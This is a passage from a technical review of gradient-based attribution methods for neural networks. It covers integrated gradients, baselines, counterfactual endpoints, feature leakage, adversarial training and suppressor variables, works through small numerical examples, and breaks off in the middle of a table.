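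Later work found that saturation affects integrated gradients more than the method's rationale suggests. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its total rise, then computed scores from each part separately for 2,500 photographs.

| Network | Point on the path where 90% of the rise is complete | Total size of scores from the flat part, relative to the rising part |
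|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 |

Completeness makes the scores from the flat part sum to only 10% of the rise, but individual scores can still be large if positive and negative ones cancel. On average, their total magnitude was about twice that of the scores from the part where most of the rise occurred. In Inception-v3, the two sets of scores also had quite different patterns, with a cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 would mean identical patterns and 0 unrelated ones.

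Miglani and colleagues recommend comparing the usual map with one that uses only the rising part of the path. In their pixel-removal test, the rising-part map did better than the full-path map on all three networks. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise finds better gradients where the output is changing quickly. However, the path in Miglani and colleagues' experiment ran from a grey image to the photograph, so the rising-part scores for Inception-v3 come, on average, from versions with less than 28% of the original contrast. These scores describe how the network recognises a washed-out picture, and someone who wants to know about the photograph itself may reasonably object.

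### What is the input being compared with?

The baseline is meant to represent the absence of whatever caused the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions roughly add up to the prediction. They add that a low score is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. They say the baseline should also carry no signal, and they use a black image for photographs.

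Researchers disagree about whether to use a black image as the baseline. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare it to the stationary road against which people measure a car's speed. In their view, both people and networks understand an image through its pixel values, and black is the natural zero for those values. They also point out that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores when its input is completely black. For such a model, integrated gradients explain only the difference between its output for the actual image and its output for the black one.

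The more serious problem is that any pixel that is black in both the photograph and the baseline scores zero, whatever its gradient, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, show this with a photograph of a Doberman, a mostly black dog. Integrated gradients ignores the black parts of the dog and gives credit to the white background.

The choice of baseline affects the result considerably. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports scores for integrated gradients on 500 photographs. The score is higher when adding the top-ranked pixels raises the output quickly and deleting them lowers it quickly. With the same network and formula, the score was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour, and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

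*FRInGe* (2026) summarises work by Sturmfels and colleagues, who argue that each baseline reflects a different idea of what it means for a feature to be missing. A common response, called expected gradients, is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the data, so that the result depends less on any one of them. Averaging also changes the question to how the input differs from a typical one. In addition, the straight line between two photographs passes through blends of the two that would not normally occur as photographs.

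In the X-ray example, the choice of baseline changes the score of the hospital's mark. The mark scores 3 against a blank film but 0 against the film of a healthy patient at the same hospital, because that film has the mark too. The first comparison would alert a doctor to the model's reliance on the mark, and the second would help her see what distinguishes this patient from others on the ward. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes clear which comparison is being made. The paper also warns against baselines that could never occur, such as the average of many weather patterns.

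The path raises the same difficulty. Dimming a photograph is a familiar operation, but Sundararajan and colleagues also scale down descriptions of molecules, where a value of 1 or 0 records whether an atom is, say, carbon. An atom that is 40% carbon does not exist. They speculate that scaling works because it switches on, one after another, the units that contribute to the prediction. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists many alternatives, including a path that gradually blurs the image and one that favours points with low gradients. These choices all affect the scores, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so researchers should report the baseline and path along with the map.

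### A score that depends on the other features

Chattopadhyay and colleagues raise a problem that no choice of baseline would fix. Their example is the function y = ab, with a baseline of a = 2 and b = 2.

For the input a = 3 and b = 5, the derivative with respect to a is b, which averages 3.5 along the path. Since a changes by 1, its score is 3.5. The derivative with respect to b is a, which averages 2.5, and b changes by 3, so its score is 7.5. The scores sum to 11, which equals 15 − 4, as completeness requires. For the input a = 3 and b = 100, b averages 51 along the path, so the score for a is 51 and the score for b is 98 × 2.5 = 245.

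The value of a is 3 in both inputs and 2 in the baseline, but a's score is almost fifteen times higher for the second input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading. Only b differs between the two inputs, so they think b is responsible for the whole increase in y from 15 to 300.

Their alternative, the average causal effect, averages over the other features. To score a = 3, one sets a to 3 in every row of the data, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the outputs, which gives E[y | do(a = 3)]. One then subtracts the average of this quantity over all the values a might take, which they treat as equally likely unless there is reason to think otherwise. Suppose a ranges from 0 to 4 with a mean of 2, and b from 0 to 100 with a mean of 50. Setting a to 3 gives an average output of 150, and the average over all values of a is 100, so a = 3 scores 50.

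| Input | Output | Integrated gradients for a and b | Average causal effect for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 5 | 15 | 3.5 and 7.5 | 50 and −90 |
| a = 3, b = 100 | 300 | 51 and 245 | 50 and 100 |

Now a has the same score in both rows. The scores no longer add up to a difference between two outputs, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues see no reason why causal effects should. Running the whole data set for every value of every feature is slow, so they approximate the average using the network's output and second derivatives near the average input. They then fit a curve to the results. On a network that reads handwritten digits, a faster way of computing the second-derivative term cut the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

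A defender of integrated gradients can answer that the score for a ought to change when b changes. Moving a from 3 back to 2 lowers the output by 5 when b is 5, and by 100 when b is 100. Anyone explaining the second prediction wants to know the effect of a when b is 100, which an average over other cases hides. Averages can even hide a feature's effect completely. If a and b both range from −1 to 1 with means of zero, the average causal effect of each is zero at every value. This includes a = 1 and b = 1, where the output is 1 but would be 0 if either feature were 0.

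The reply is right about the average causal effect, but it only partly justifies the number 51. Moving a from 2 to 3 adds 2 to the output while b is still at its baseline and 100 once b has reached its final value. The midpoint, 51, divides the credit fairly but is not the effect of changing a in either situation. Impossibility theorems show that this gap between assigned credit and actual effect extends to a wide class of attribution methods.

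An experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether integrated gradients or average causal effects are better in practice. They trained a small network to classify sequences in which only the first three values carried any information about the class. Integrated gradients gave those values 0.51, 0.28 and 0.20, and the average causal effects were 0.48, 0.72 and 0. Across a million test sequences, replacing the first value with noise changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none.

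The zero for the third value supports their method, but the order of the first two supports integrated gradients. The average causal effect ranks the second value higher, although replacing it changed almost nothing. They explain the 0.20 by correlations between the inputs, but integrated gradients depend only on the network, the input and the baseline, and are zero for any feature the network ignores. More likely, the output does vary with the third value somewhere along the path, though too little to change a prediction.

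### Using a real counterfactual as the endpoint

People who ask why a model classified an image as a Doberman probably want to know why it didn't choose another breed. Few have in mind a comparison with a black image or an average, though these are convenient baselines. Several methods therefore look for a counterfactual, an altered version of the input that the model classifies differently, and attribute the difference between the two outputs to the features that changed.

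Zhuo and Ge want the baseline to belong to another class, look realistic and be related to the input. A black image meets none of these conditions. Their method starts with a real example of another class, called the reference. Beginning from the input, it repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer closer to those of the reference. The final image is the baseline, and the method adds up the gradients along the series of images leading to it. Completeness still holds in theory, because it holds for any path.

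They illustrate the benefit with f = max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 3. On the straight line from zero, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so integrated gradients give x₂ a score of 0. The new path ends at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 and gives x₂ some credit, which they find more intuitive. Whether this attribution is more accurate depends on the intervention. Setting x₂ alone to 0 leaves the output at 3. But if x₁ alone is set to 0, x₂ holds the output at 2, so bringing the output down to 0 requires lowering x₂ as well.

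In their pixel-deletion test on ImageNet, where lower is better, the new method scored 0.115 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.205. Expected gradients, which use unaltered examples of another class as baselines, scored 0.116. On this measure, nearly all the improvement could come from comparing with a real example rather than from the search. The search helped more in the reverse test, which adds pixels. There the new method scored 0.656 and expected gradients scored 0.557.

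*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) searches for counterfactuals in tabular data, such as credit applications. The search favors counterfactuals that resemble real cases and require few, small changes, and the user can rule out impossible changes, such as a person getting younger. The method records the gradient of the model's output at every step of the search and scores each feature by the size of its average gradient.

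This method is less similar to integrated gradients than it looks. The search starts from random numbers, not from the applicant, so many of the gradients are computed for people unlike her. The method also never multiplies the gradients by how far each feature moved, so the scores have no sign, do not add up to the change in the output, and can be high even for a feature that the user has forbidden to change. The scores show which features the model was sensitive to during the search, but this does not amount to an explanation of why this application failed.

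Using gradients to search for an input that gets the desired output works reasonably well for tabular data but tends to go wrong for images. The usual method penalises the input's distance from the original. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, explain that for images this method often finds adversarial examples, which look unchanged but get a very different prediction.

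A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains about 200,000 numbers. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and that the logit's derivative with respect to each number is only 0.001 in size. If the gradient stays roughly constant, shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that favours the new label moves the logit by 200,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 2, and nobody would notice the difference in the image. Closing a smiling mouth means changing far fewer pixels by far more, in a pattern that need not follow the gradient. The penalty on distance also steers the search towards the invisible change. The result is a true counterfactual about the network, since the altered image really does get another label, but it doesn't show which visible features mattered.

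Zhuo and Ge's method uses the same kind of search, but without the limit that keeps an attack close to the original image. They say that its endpoint is neither an attack nor a standard counterfactual, and that it stays close to real images of the other class. However, the quantity they minimise doesn't require the endpoint to stay close to real images, because it compares activations rather than images.

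Goldwasser and Hooker avoid the problem by searching over the inputs to a generator instead of over pixels. They train the generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and find the list that best reproduces the original. They then adjust the list by gradient until the classifier's output reaches the target, so every image along the way is one the generator can produce. In one case, a classifier had misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The search lengthened the stroke at the top left, and the probability of a 6 rose from 0.15 to 0.70. Part of that rise came from reproducing the digit with the generator, which had already brought the probability to 0.27 before the stroke was lengthened.

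For photographs of faces, they also score how much each attribute changed, such as smiling or wearing glasses. Separate models estimate each attribute in both images, and the score is the difference between the two estimates. These scores are easier to read than a map of pixels, but they don't measure how much each change affected the classifier. If the generator adds glasses whenever it makes a face older, glasses and age will both score highly even if the classifier responds only to age.

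## The view that ordinary training makes gradients unreliable

Integrated gradients change how an analyst uses the gradients without changing the network. Two papers, from 2020 and 2021, argue that the problem is in the network itself. Both accept that a partial derivative correctly describes the effect of a tiny change. But they argue that ordinary training rewards correct predictions and barely constrains the gradients, so the largest derivatives need not belong to the features that a prediction depends on. Later work has mostly tried to train networks with better gradients, but those gradients may not explain the network that someone originally wanted to understand.

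### One function added to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, begin with softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits. Choose any function g(x) of the input and add it to the logit fᵢ of every class. The probability of class i stays the same, because e^g cancels:

e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = (e^g · e^fᵢ) / (e^g · Σⱼ e^fⱼ) = e^fᵢ / Σⱼ e^fⱼ.

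The gradient of the logit does change:

∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g.

Since g can be any function, the gradient of a logit can take any value without changing any prediction. In the toy X-ray classifier, the pneumonia logit is 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the healthy logit is 2. The table shows the effect of adding −3x₂ or −5x₂ to both logits for a film with a cloudiness of 0.5 and the hospital's mark.

| | Original | After adding −3x₂ | After adding −5x₂ |
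|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia logit | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy logit | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Derivative of the pneumonia logit for the mark | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Derivative of the probability for the mark | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The three classifiers agree on every patient's diagnosis, but a saliency map of the pneumonia logit would highlight the mark for the first classifier and not for the second. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path, has the same problem. With a blank film as the baseline, its attributions to the mark for the pneumonia logit are 3, 0 and −2 across the three classifiers, even though completeness holds each time.

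The argument applies only to methods that use one logit on its own. In the difference between two logits, g cancels, so pneumonia minus healthy is 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 for all three classifiers and its derivatives are always 2 and 3. g also cancels in the probabilities and the loss, so their gradients are unaffected. A two-class network with a single output is unaffected too, because it has no second logit to shift. The argument doesn't refute the counterfactual view either, because the derivative of 0 in the second classifier is correct about the pneumonia logit, which doesn't determine the diagnosis on its own.

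Srinivas and Fleuret try to extend the doubt to loss gradients by adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by 10. This is a weaker objection than the softmax shift, because checking the gradient against a small but finite edit would reveal the discrepancy. Over a step of 0.01, for example, the ripple changes the average slope by at most 0.2. Their more practical worry is that the loss gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, so noise left over from training can exceed it.

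### Logits as a model of what images look like

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that the maps from ordinary networks often resemble the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also describe, unintentionally, how likely different images are. They define a joint density over images and classes,

p(x, y = i) = e^fᵢ(x) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back the softmax probabilities, so this density is consistent with the classifier. They call it the implicit density model. If the classes are equally common, the logit equals log p(x | y = i) plus a constant, and therefore

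∇fᵢ(x) = ∇ log p(x | y = i).

On this reading, the gradient of the "zebra" logit points towards images that are more typical of zebras, which may differ from the direction that best separates zebras from horses. A rearrangement of the softmax formula separates the two:

fᵢ = log pᵢ + log Σⱼ e^fⱼ.

The first term is the log of the predicted probability. The second is the same for every class and, up to a constant, measures how likely the image is regardless of class. Adding g changes only the second term. A pixel can therefore have a large logit gradient because brightening it would make the photograph more typical, without affecting which class the model predicts.

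The usual loss contains only log pᵢ, so it does not reward a good density model. To test whether the density matters for gradients, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version with score matching, which pushes the gradients of the implicit density towards those of the real data, another to push those gradients the opposite way, and another with a penalty on the size of its gradients. They then generated images by starting from random inputs and following each network's logit gradient uphill, and checked whether a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

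| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Score matching reversed | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They also set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average colour. Accuracy held up best for the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks and worst for the reversed one, as the hypothesis predicts. Two other results fit the hypothesis less well. The gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images, although it isn't designed to match the data's density, and the ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Such a poor density model is unlikely to be the whole reason ordinary gradients have any structure.

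They advise against using logit gradients for explanation. They also recommend judging pixel-removal tests by changes in probability or accuracy, since a fall in the logit may show only that the edited picture looks less natural.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Switching to probabilities would address the softmax problem but not the results of Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021). In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, they tested the assumption behind saliency maps that features with larger gradients matter more to the prediction.

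One test is to delete pixels and measure how far the network's output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues warned about their own version of this test that a network may fail on such images only because it never saw anything like them. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove-and-retrain. The experimenter deletes the chosen pixels from both the training and test images, then trains a new network on what is left. The new network can learn to handle the blanks, so its accuracy reflects how much the remaining pixels reveal about the label.

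Shah and colleagues turned this into a comparison called DiffROAR. They rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients in a trained network. From these rankings they build one data set that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. They train a new network on each and subtract:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

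A positive score means that the pixels with large gradients hold more information about the label. A random ranking scores zero on average.

The results depended on the data and the network. Small fully connected networks scored above zero on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing they did no better than a random ranking for most values of k. ResNets, a standard kind of image network, did worse. Their scores were negative whenever k was below 40%, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, which sorts 80,000 photographs into ten broad classes. A negative score means that a new network learned more from the pixels the gradient ranked lowest than from the same number it ranked highest.

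Loss gradients also scored below zero on both data sets when k was under 30%. Adding the same function to every logit does not change the loss gradient, so the softmax shift cannot be the whole explanation. The scores varied by network, however. With 20% of the pixels kept, DenseNet-121 scored about −5 points, Inception-v3 about 2 and VGG-11 about 1, so the gradients of some ordinary networks are better described as uninformative than as backwards.

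A gradient can describe a network correctly and still get a negative DiffROAR score. Suppose a network recognises birds only by their beaks, and its gradient is large only there. A new network trained on pictures without beaks may do very well by using the wings, and DiffROAR would then score the correct gradient poorly. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, retraining measures predictive relevance, while the question was about functional relevance. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the new networks learn the same features as the old one, and cite evidence that similar networks usually do. When they skipped the retraining, ordinary ResNets still failed but the fully connected networks passed. They therefore built a data set in which they knew where the evidence for each label was.

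### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square patch with two diagonals, whatever the class. The digit appears at the top or bottom at random.

Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel of the null block to zero, the predicted class stayed the same for almost every image. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks, so anyone who trusted them would conclude that the network was relying on the null block, which holds no evidence about the class.

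They suspected that the gradient highlights both where the evidence is in this image and where it appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. As a control, they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top. These networks' gradients were large in the top block and small in the bottom one. The null pattern was the same as before, so its shape alone could not have caused the earlier result. The control networks' accuracy fell from 100% to about 55% on images with the digit at the bottom, which shows that they had learned the position too.

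Defenders of the counterfactual view can reasonably answer that the gradient correctly measures how the network responds to changes in the null block. A network that looks for digits in both blocks should respond to a faint stroke there, since a digit would count as evidence. Shah and colleagues grant that this seems natural in hindsight. But they reply that people use attributions to find which part of an image led to the prediction, so if an attribution highlights the null block, people will think the null pattern mattered.

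The null pattern may still have had some influence. Besides plain gradients, Shah and colleagues tried integrated gradients and four more methods on the same networks, and all of them highlighted the null block. One of the four was occlusion, which covers a small patch of the image and measures how much the output changes. If covering part of the null block changed the output, the network did respond to the pattern, at least weakly. Blanking the whole block almost never changed the predicted class, but when a network is nearly certain, its score for that class can drop without changing the prediction. Measuring the change in the logits would have shown how much the pattern contributed.

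Some later authors treat leakage as real reliance. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, define it as a classifier's use of uninformative artefacts. They try to remove it by editing the weights of one layer so that an image with the artefact produces the same activations as a clean copy. Correcting the response to the null pattern would be unnecessary if leakage were only a sensitivity to digits that might have been there.

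### Ten coordinates, worked through

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input is a row of blocks. One randomly chosen block in the first half carries a signal that reveals the label, and every other block holds only weak noise. The network has one hidden layer of unlimited width. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, one that gets even its least certain training example right by the largest possible amount for a given size of weights. The theorem states that there is such a classifier whose loss gradient has the same size on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second half, so the gradient doesn't identify which block carries the signal in a given input.

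In the smallest version of the problem, an input is ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, the rest are 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero number. Only ten inputs are possible. The classifier in the proof, rescaled to make the arithmetic easier, is

f(x) = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

For the input with x₃ = 1, s = 1 and f = 2. Slightly lowering any of the first five numbers reduces f by 2 per unit, and slightly raising any of them increases f by 1 per unit, because the input is at a corner of the function. Whichever slope the software returns, it is the same for all five numbers, but only x₃ holds any evidence. Setting x₃ to 0 reduces f to 0, whereas setting x₁ to 0 changes nothing because x₁ is already 0.

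Gradient times input gets this case right because it multiplies the derivatives of the four empty positions by zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also get it right, giving x₃ a score of 2 and everything else 0. Both results depend on the empty positions being exactly zero, the baseline value. But the null block in BlockMNIST contains bright lines on black, and multiplying by the input leaves those lines in the map.

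### Adversarial training as a cure

The same experiments suggested adversarial training as a remedy. In this method, the program looks for a small change to each training image that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. Researchers originally developed it to defend against people who tamper with inputs.

Networks trained in this way passed the tests that ordinary ones failed. Shah and colleagues found positive DiffROAR scores for robust fully connected networks at every value of k below 100%, and robust ResNets also did reasonably well. Allowing larger changes during training raised the scores further. On BlockMNIST, the robust networks' gradients were large on the digit and small on the null block.

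The ten-number problem helps to explain the difference. Shah and colleagues could not derive the robust classifier, but they conjecture that, up to scale, it is

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], for i = 1 to 5.

Each position now has its own threshold, and a number between −⅓ and ⅓ contributes nothing. The following comparison of the two classifiers uses the input with x₃ = 1 and the slope for a small decrease.

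| | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Derivative for x₃ | 2 | 3 |
| Derivative for x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₅ | 2 | 0 |
| Output after lowering every number by 0.35 | −1.5 | 0.75 |

The classifiers agree on all ten possible inputs and differ only on inputs that never occur. In the ordinary classifier, five small reductions add up and reverse the answer. To resist that attack, the robust classifier must ignore small numbers in the empty positions, which also removes the leakage. Shah and colleagues propose the formula for attacks of nearly 0.5, but it fails above 0.4, so it can't be quite right. A higher threshold would fix it without bringing the leakage back.

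Real networks show a partial version of this effect. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) measures leakage on BlockMNIST as the overall size of the integrated gradients in the null block. Leakage was 3.657 for an ordinary network, 3.324 after adversarial training with a one-step attack, and 2.313 after adversarial training with a strong, many-step attack. Penalising the size of the gradients raised accuracy under one kind of attack from 0% to 21% but lowered leakage only to 3.461, so a network can become more robust without leaking much less. Because the measure is an absolute size rather than a share of the total, it would also fall if a network's scores shrank everywhere.

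### Why robust gradients look better

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the improvement through the data manifold, the thin, curved surface that realistic images occupy within the space of all combinations of pixel values. Most of those combinations look like static. A realistic image stays realistic only if it changes along the surface.

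Suppose that an input has two numbers and that x₂ is 0 in all real data, so the data manifold is the line x₂ = 0. The classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ has the gradient (3, 4), and 16/25, or 64%, of its squared length points off the line. The classifier 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ gives the same output on all real data, but less than 3% of its squared gradient points off the line. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, when very small random noise is added to the input, this share equals the average squared change in the output from the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by the average squared change from all of the noise. A network's gradient therefore lies along the manifold exactly when the network is robust to off-manifold noise.

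They offer a reason, though not a proof, why training for robustness would make a network less sensitive off the manifold than along it. The training penalizes sensitivity in every direction. Sensitivity along the manifold helps the network distinguish classes, so reducing it lowers accuracy, but sensitivity off the manifold doesn't help classify the training images and can be reduced without that loss. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Networks with little robustness training were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. More training reduced off-manifold sensitivity and left on-manifold sensitivity roughly constant. Past a certain point both fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients began to look worse again.

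Realistic directions still include changes to irrelevant background, so Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier are zero on the distractor. They also tested networks on images of handwritten digits with the letter A added as a distractor. An ordinary network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and a robust network reacted much less. Gradients from ordinary training therefore partly separate the signal from the distractor, at least on this data, though not as well as gradients from robust training.

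The division into signal and distractor is statistical, so it is of limited use for causal questions about the world. The hospital's mark predicts pneumonia, so it counts as signal, and even the best possible classifier for those films may have a large gradient on it. For similar reasons, Srinivas and colleagues don't expect clean maps when every part of an image carries some information about the class. They also judged the gradients of real networks by how closely they resembled those of an image generator, because nobody has the best possible classifier to compare with. That resemblance is evidence that the maps are realistic, but only indirect evidence that they show what the network uses.

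A more recent theory explains why the robust maps highlight so few pixels. An attacker who can shift every pixel by up to ε can change the output by up to about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so a network that resists the attack needs a small sum. In the ten-number problem, the sum is 10 for the ordinary classifier and 3 for the robust one. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* that a close variant of adversarial training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average of this sum plus a measure of complexity. Penalties of this form tend to push many derivatives to zero. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, in the limit where the amount of data grows to infinity and the attack size shrinks to zero, but Lunk and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNets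 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Sparsity did not increase when they limited the total distance an attack could move the image instead of the shift in each pixel. But Shah and colleagues used attacks with a total-distance limit for the BlockMNIST networks whose gradients avoided the null block, so sparsity and the absence of leakage evidently need separate explanations.

### Smoothing, and what the cure costs

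Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training makes saliency maps steadier when noise is added to the input, but can also make them change a good deal between two inputs for which the network's logits are nearly the same. To reduce this change, they added a block early in the network that blurs its internal feature maps, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original maps. They trained the whole network adversarially.

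| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Sparsity of the map (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Change in the map relative to the change in logits (lower is steadier) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness in a pixel-removal test (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Smoothing recovered very little of the lost steadiness here and more on pictures of clothing, but it did not reach the ordinary network's level in any of the main comparisons. The maps became far sparser, while their faithfulness barely improved. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised classes, accuracy on normal images fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% when smoothing was added.

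People still preferred the new maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a map gave them enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 after adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. When shown all three maps side by side, 58% of the students chose the smoothed one as the easiest to understand. But the ratings only measure how convincing the maps are, because the students could not check which map accurately described its network, and a tidy map of the object would convince people whether or not the network used the object.

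### Does a retrained network explain the original?

The gradients of a robust network describe that network, not the ordinary one it replaces. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten points, so the original was right and its replacement wrong on at least about a tenth of the test images. Explaining how the replacement classifies those images can't explain the original's answers. Even if two networks always gave the same answers, the gradients of one could misdescribe the other. The two classifiers in the ten-number problem agree on every possible input but respond differently to a small change in x₁. The ordinary classifier is sensitive to that change, and someone who wants to know how it would fail under tampering needs the gradient that shows this.

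Srinivas and Fleuret found some evidence on the other side. They used the gradients of each of their four CIFAR-100 networks to choose pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels that could be removed with little effect on it. Another network's gradients can therefore be better than a network's own at predicting the effect of removing many pixels at once.

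The likely reason is that both networks recognise objects from roughly the same parts of the image, and the regularised network's map shows those parts with less noise. That map would not reveal features that only the original network uses. If retraining removed a pneumonia classifier's dependence on the hospital's mark, the new map would not highlight the mark, and a doctor who used it to check the old classifier would miss a feature that adds 3 to the logit. The improved gradients are a good reason to use the retrained network if the hospital can accept the loss of accuracy. A hospital that keeps the old network has to examine it directly, by differentiating a probability or a difference of logits and then editing the X-ray to see whether the diagnosis changes.

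## The view that a model alone cannot reveal what causes the target

Editing an X-ray and rerunning the network shows what the network's diagnosis depends on, but on the most sceptical of the four views, no amount of such testing can show what causes pneumonia, or even what is related to it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that popular attribution methods systematically give importance to features unrelated to the target, even when the model is optimal and the gradients are exact. A feature may have a large weight because it carries information about the target, or because it helps to remove noise from another feature. The weight alone does not distinguish these cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the data or of the process that generated them.

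### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues judge methods by a minimal standard, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a feature a nonzero score only when the feature is statistically associated with the target:

eⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent,

where eⱼ is the score of feature Xⱼ and Y is the target. With real data, "nonzero" means significantly different from zero.

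The standard does not test whether a feature causes the target. A method can give the hospital's mark a high score and still meet the standard, because the mark predicts pneumonia. Haufe and colleagues call meeting the standard necessary but not sufficient for the ways people use attributions.

Gradient-based attributions can fail on suppressor variables, which help a model only by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model subtracts the part of blood pressure that age explains, so it must give age a weight even though age is unrelated to the disease.

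### Example A: a feature that contains only noise

Haufe and colleagues work with two small examples. In Example A, the label Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂,

where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. On its own, X₂ is useless, and a classifier that had nothing else would do no better than a coin toss. But X₂ helps to predict the noise in X₁. The best estimate of H₁ is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × X₂, or about 1.01X₂. Subtracting this estimate from X₁ leaves Y plus noise with a variance of only 0.29, which raises the accuracy of the best classifier from 87% to 97%.

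Scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to 1, that classifier is

f(x) = 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂.

The model's gradient is (0.70, −0.71) at every input, so X₂, which is unrelated to the target, has a slightly larger derivative in absolute value than X₁. If X₂ had a variance of 0.1 and the same correlation with H₁, its weight would be 2.3 times that of X₁ in absolute value. Keeping only the top-ranked features would therefore not remove suppressors such as X₂.

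A simpler model would not help either. A linear model with two weights is about as transparent as a model can be, but anyone who used those weights to judge what matters for Y would still be wrong about X₂.

### Example B: changing the input and changing the world

In Example B, X₂ and Y are independent, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, recovers Y exactly. Its derivative with respect to each feature is 1. The table starts from a case where Y = 1 and X₂ = 2.

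| | X₁ | X₂ | Model's output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ raised by 1 at the model's input | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂ raised by 1 in the world | −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

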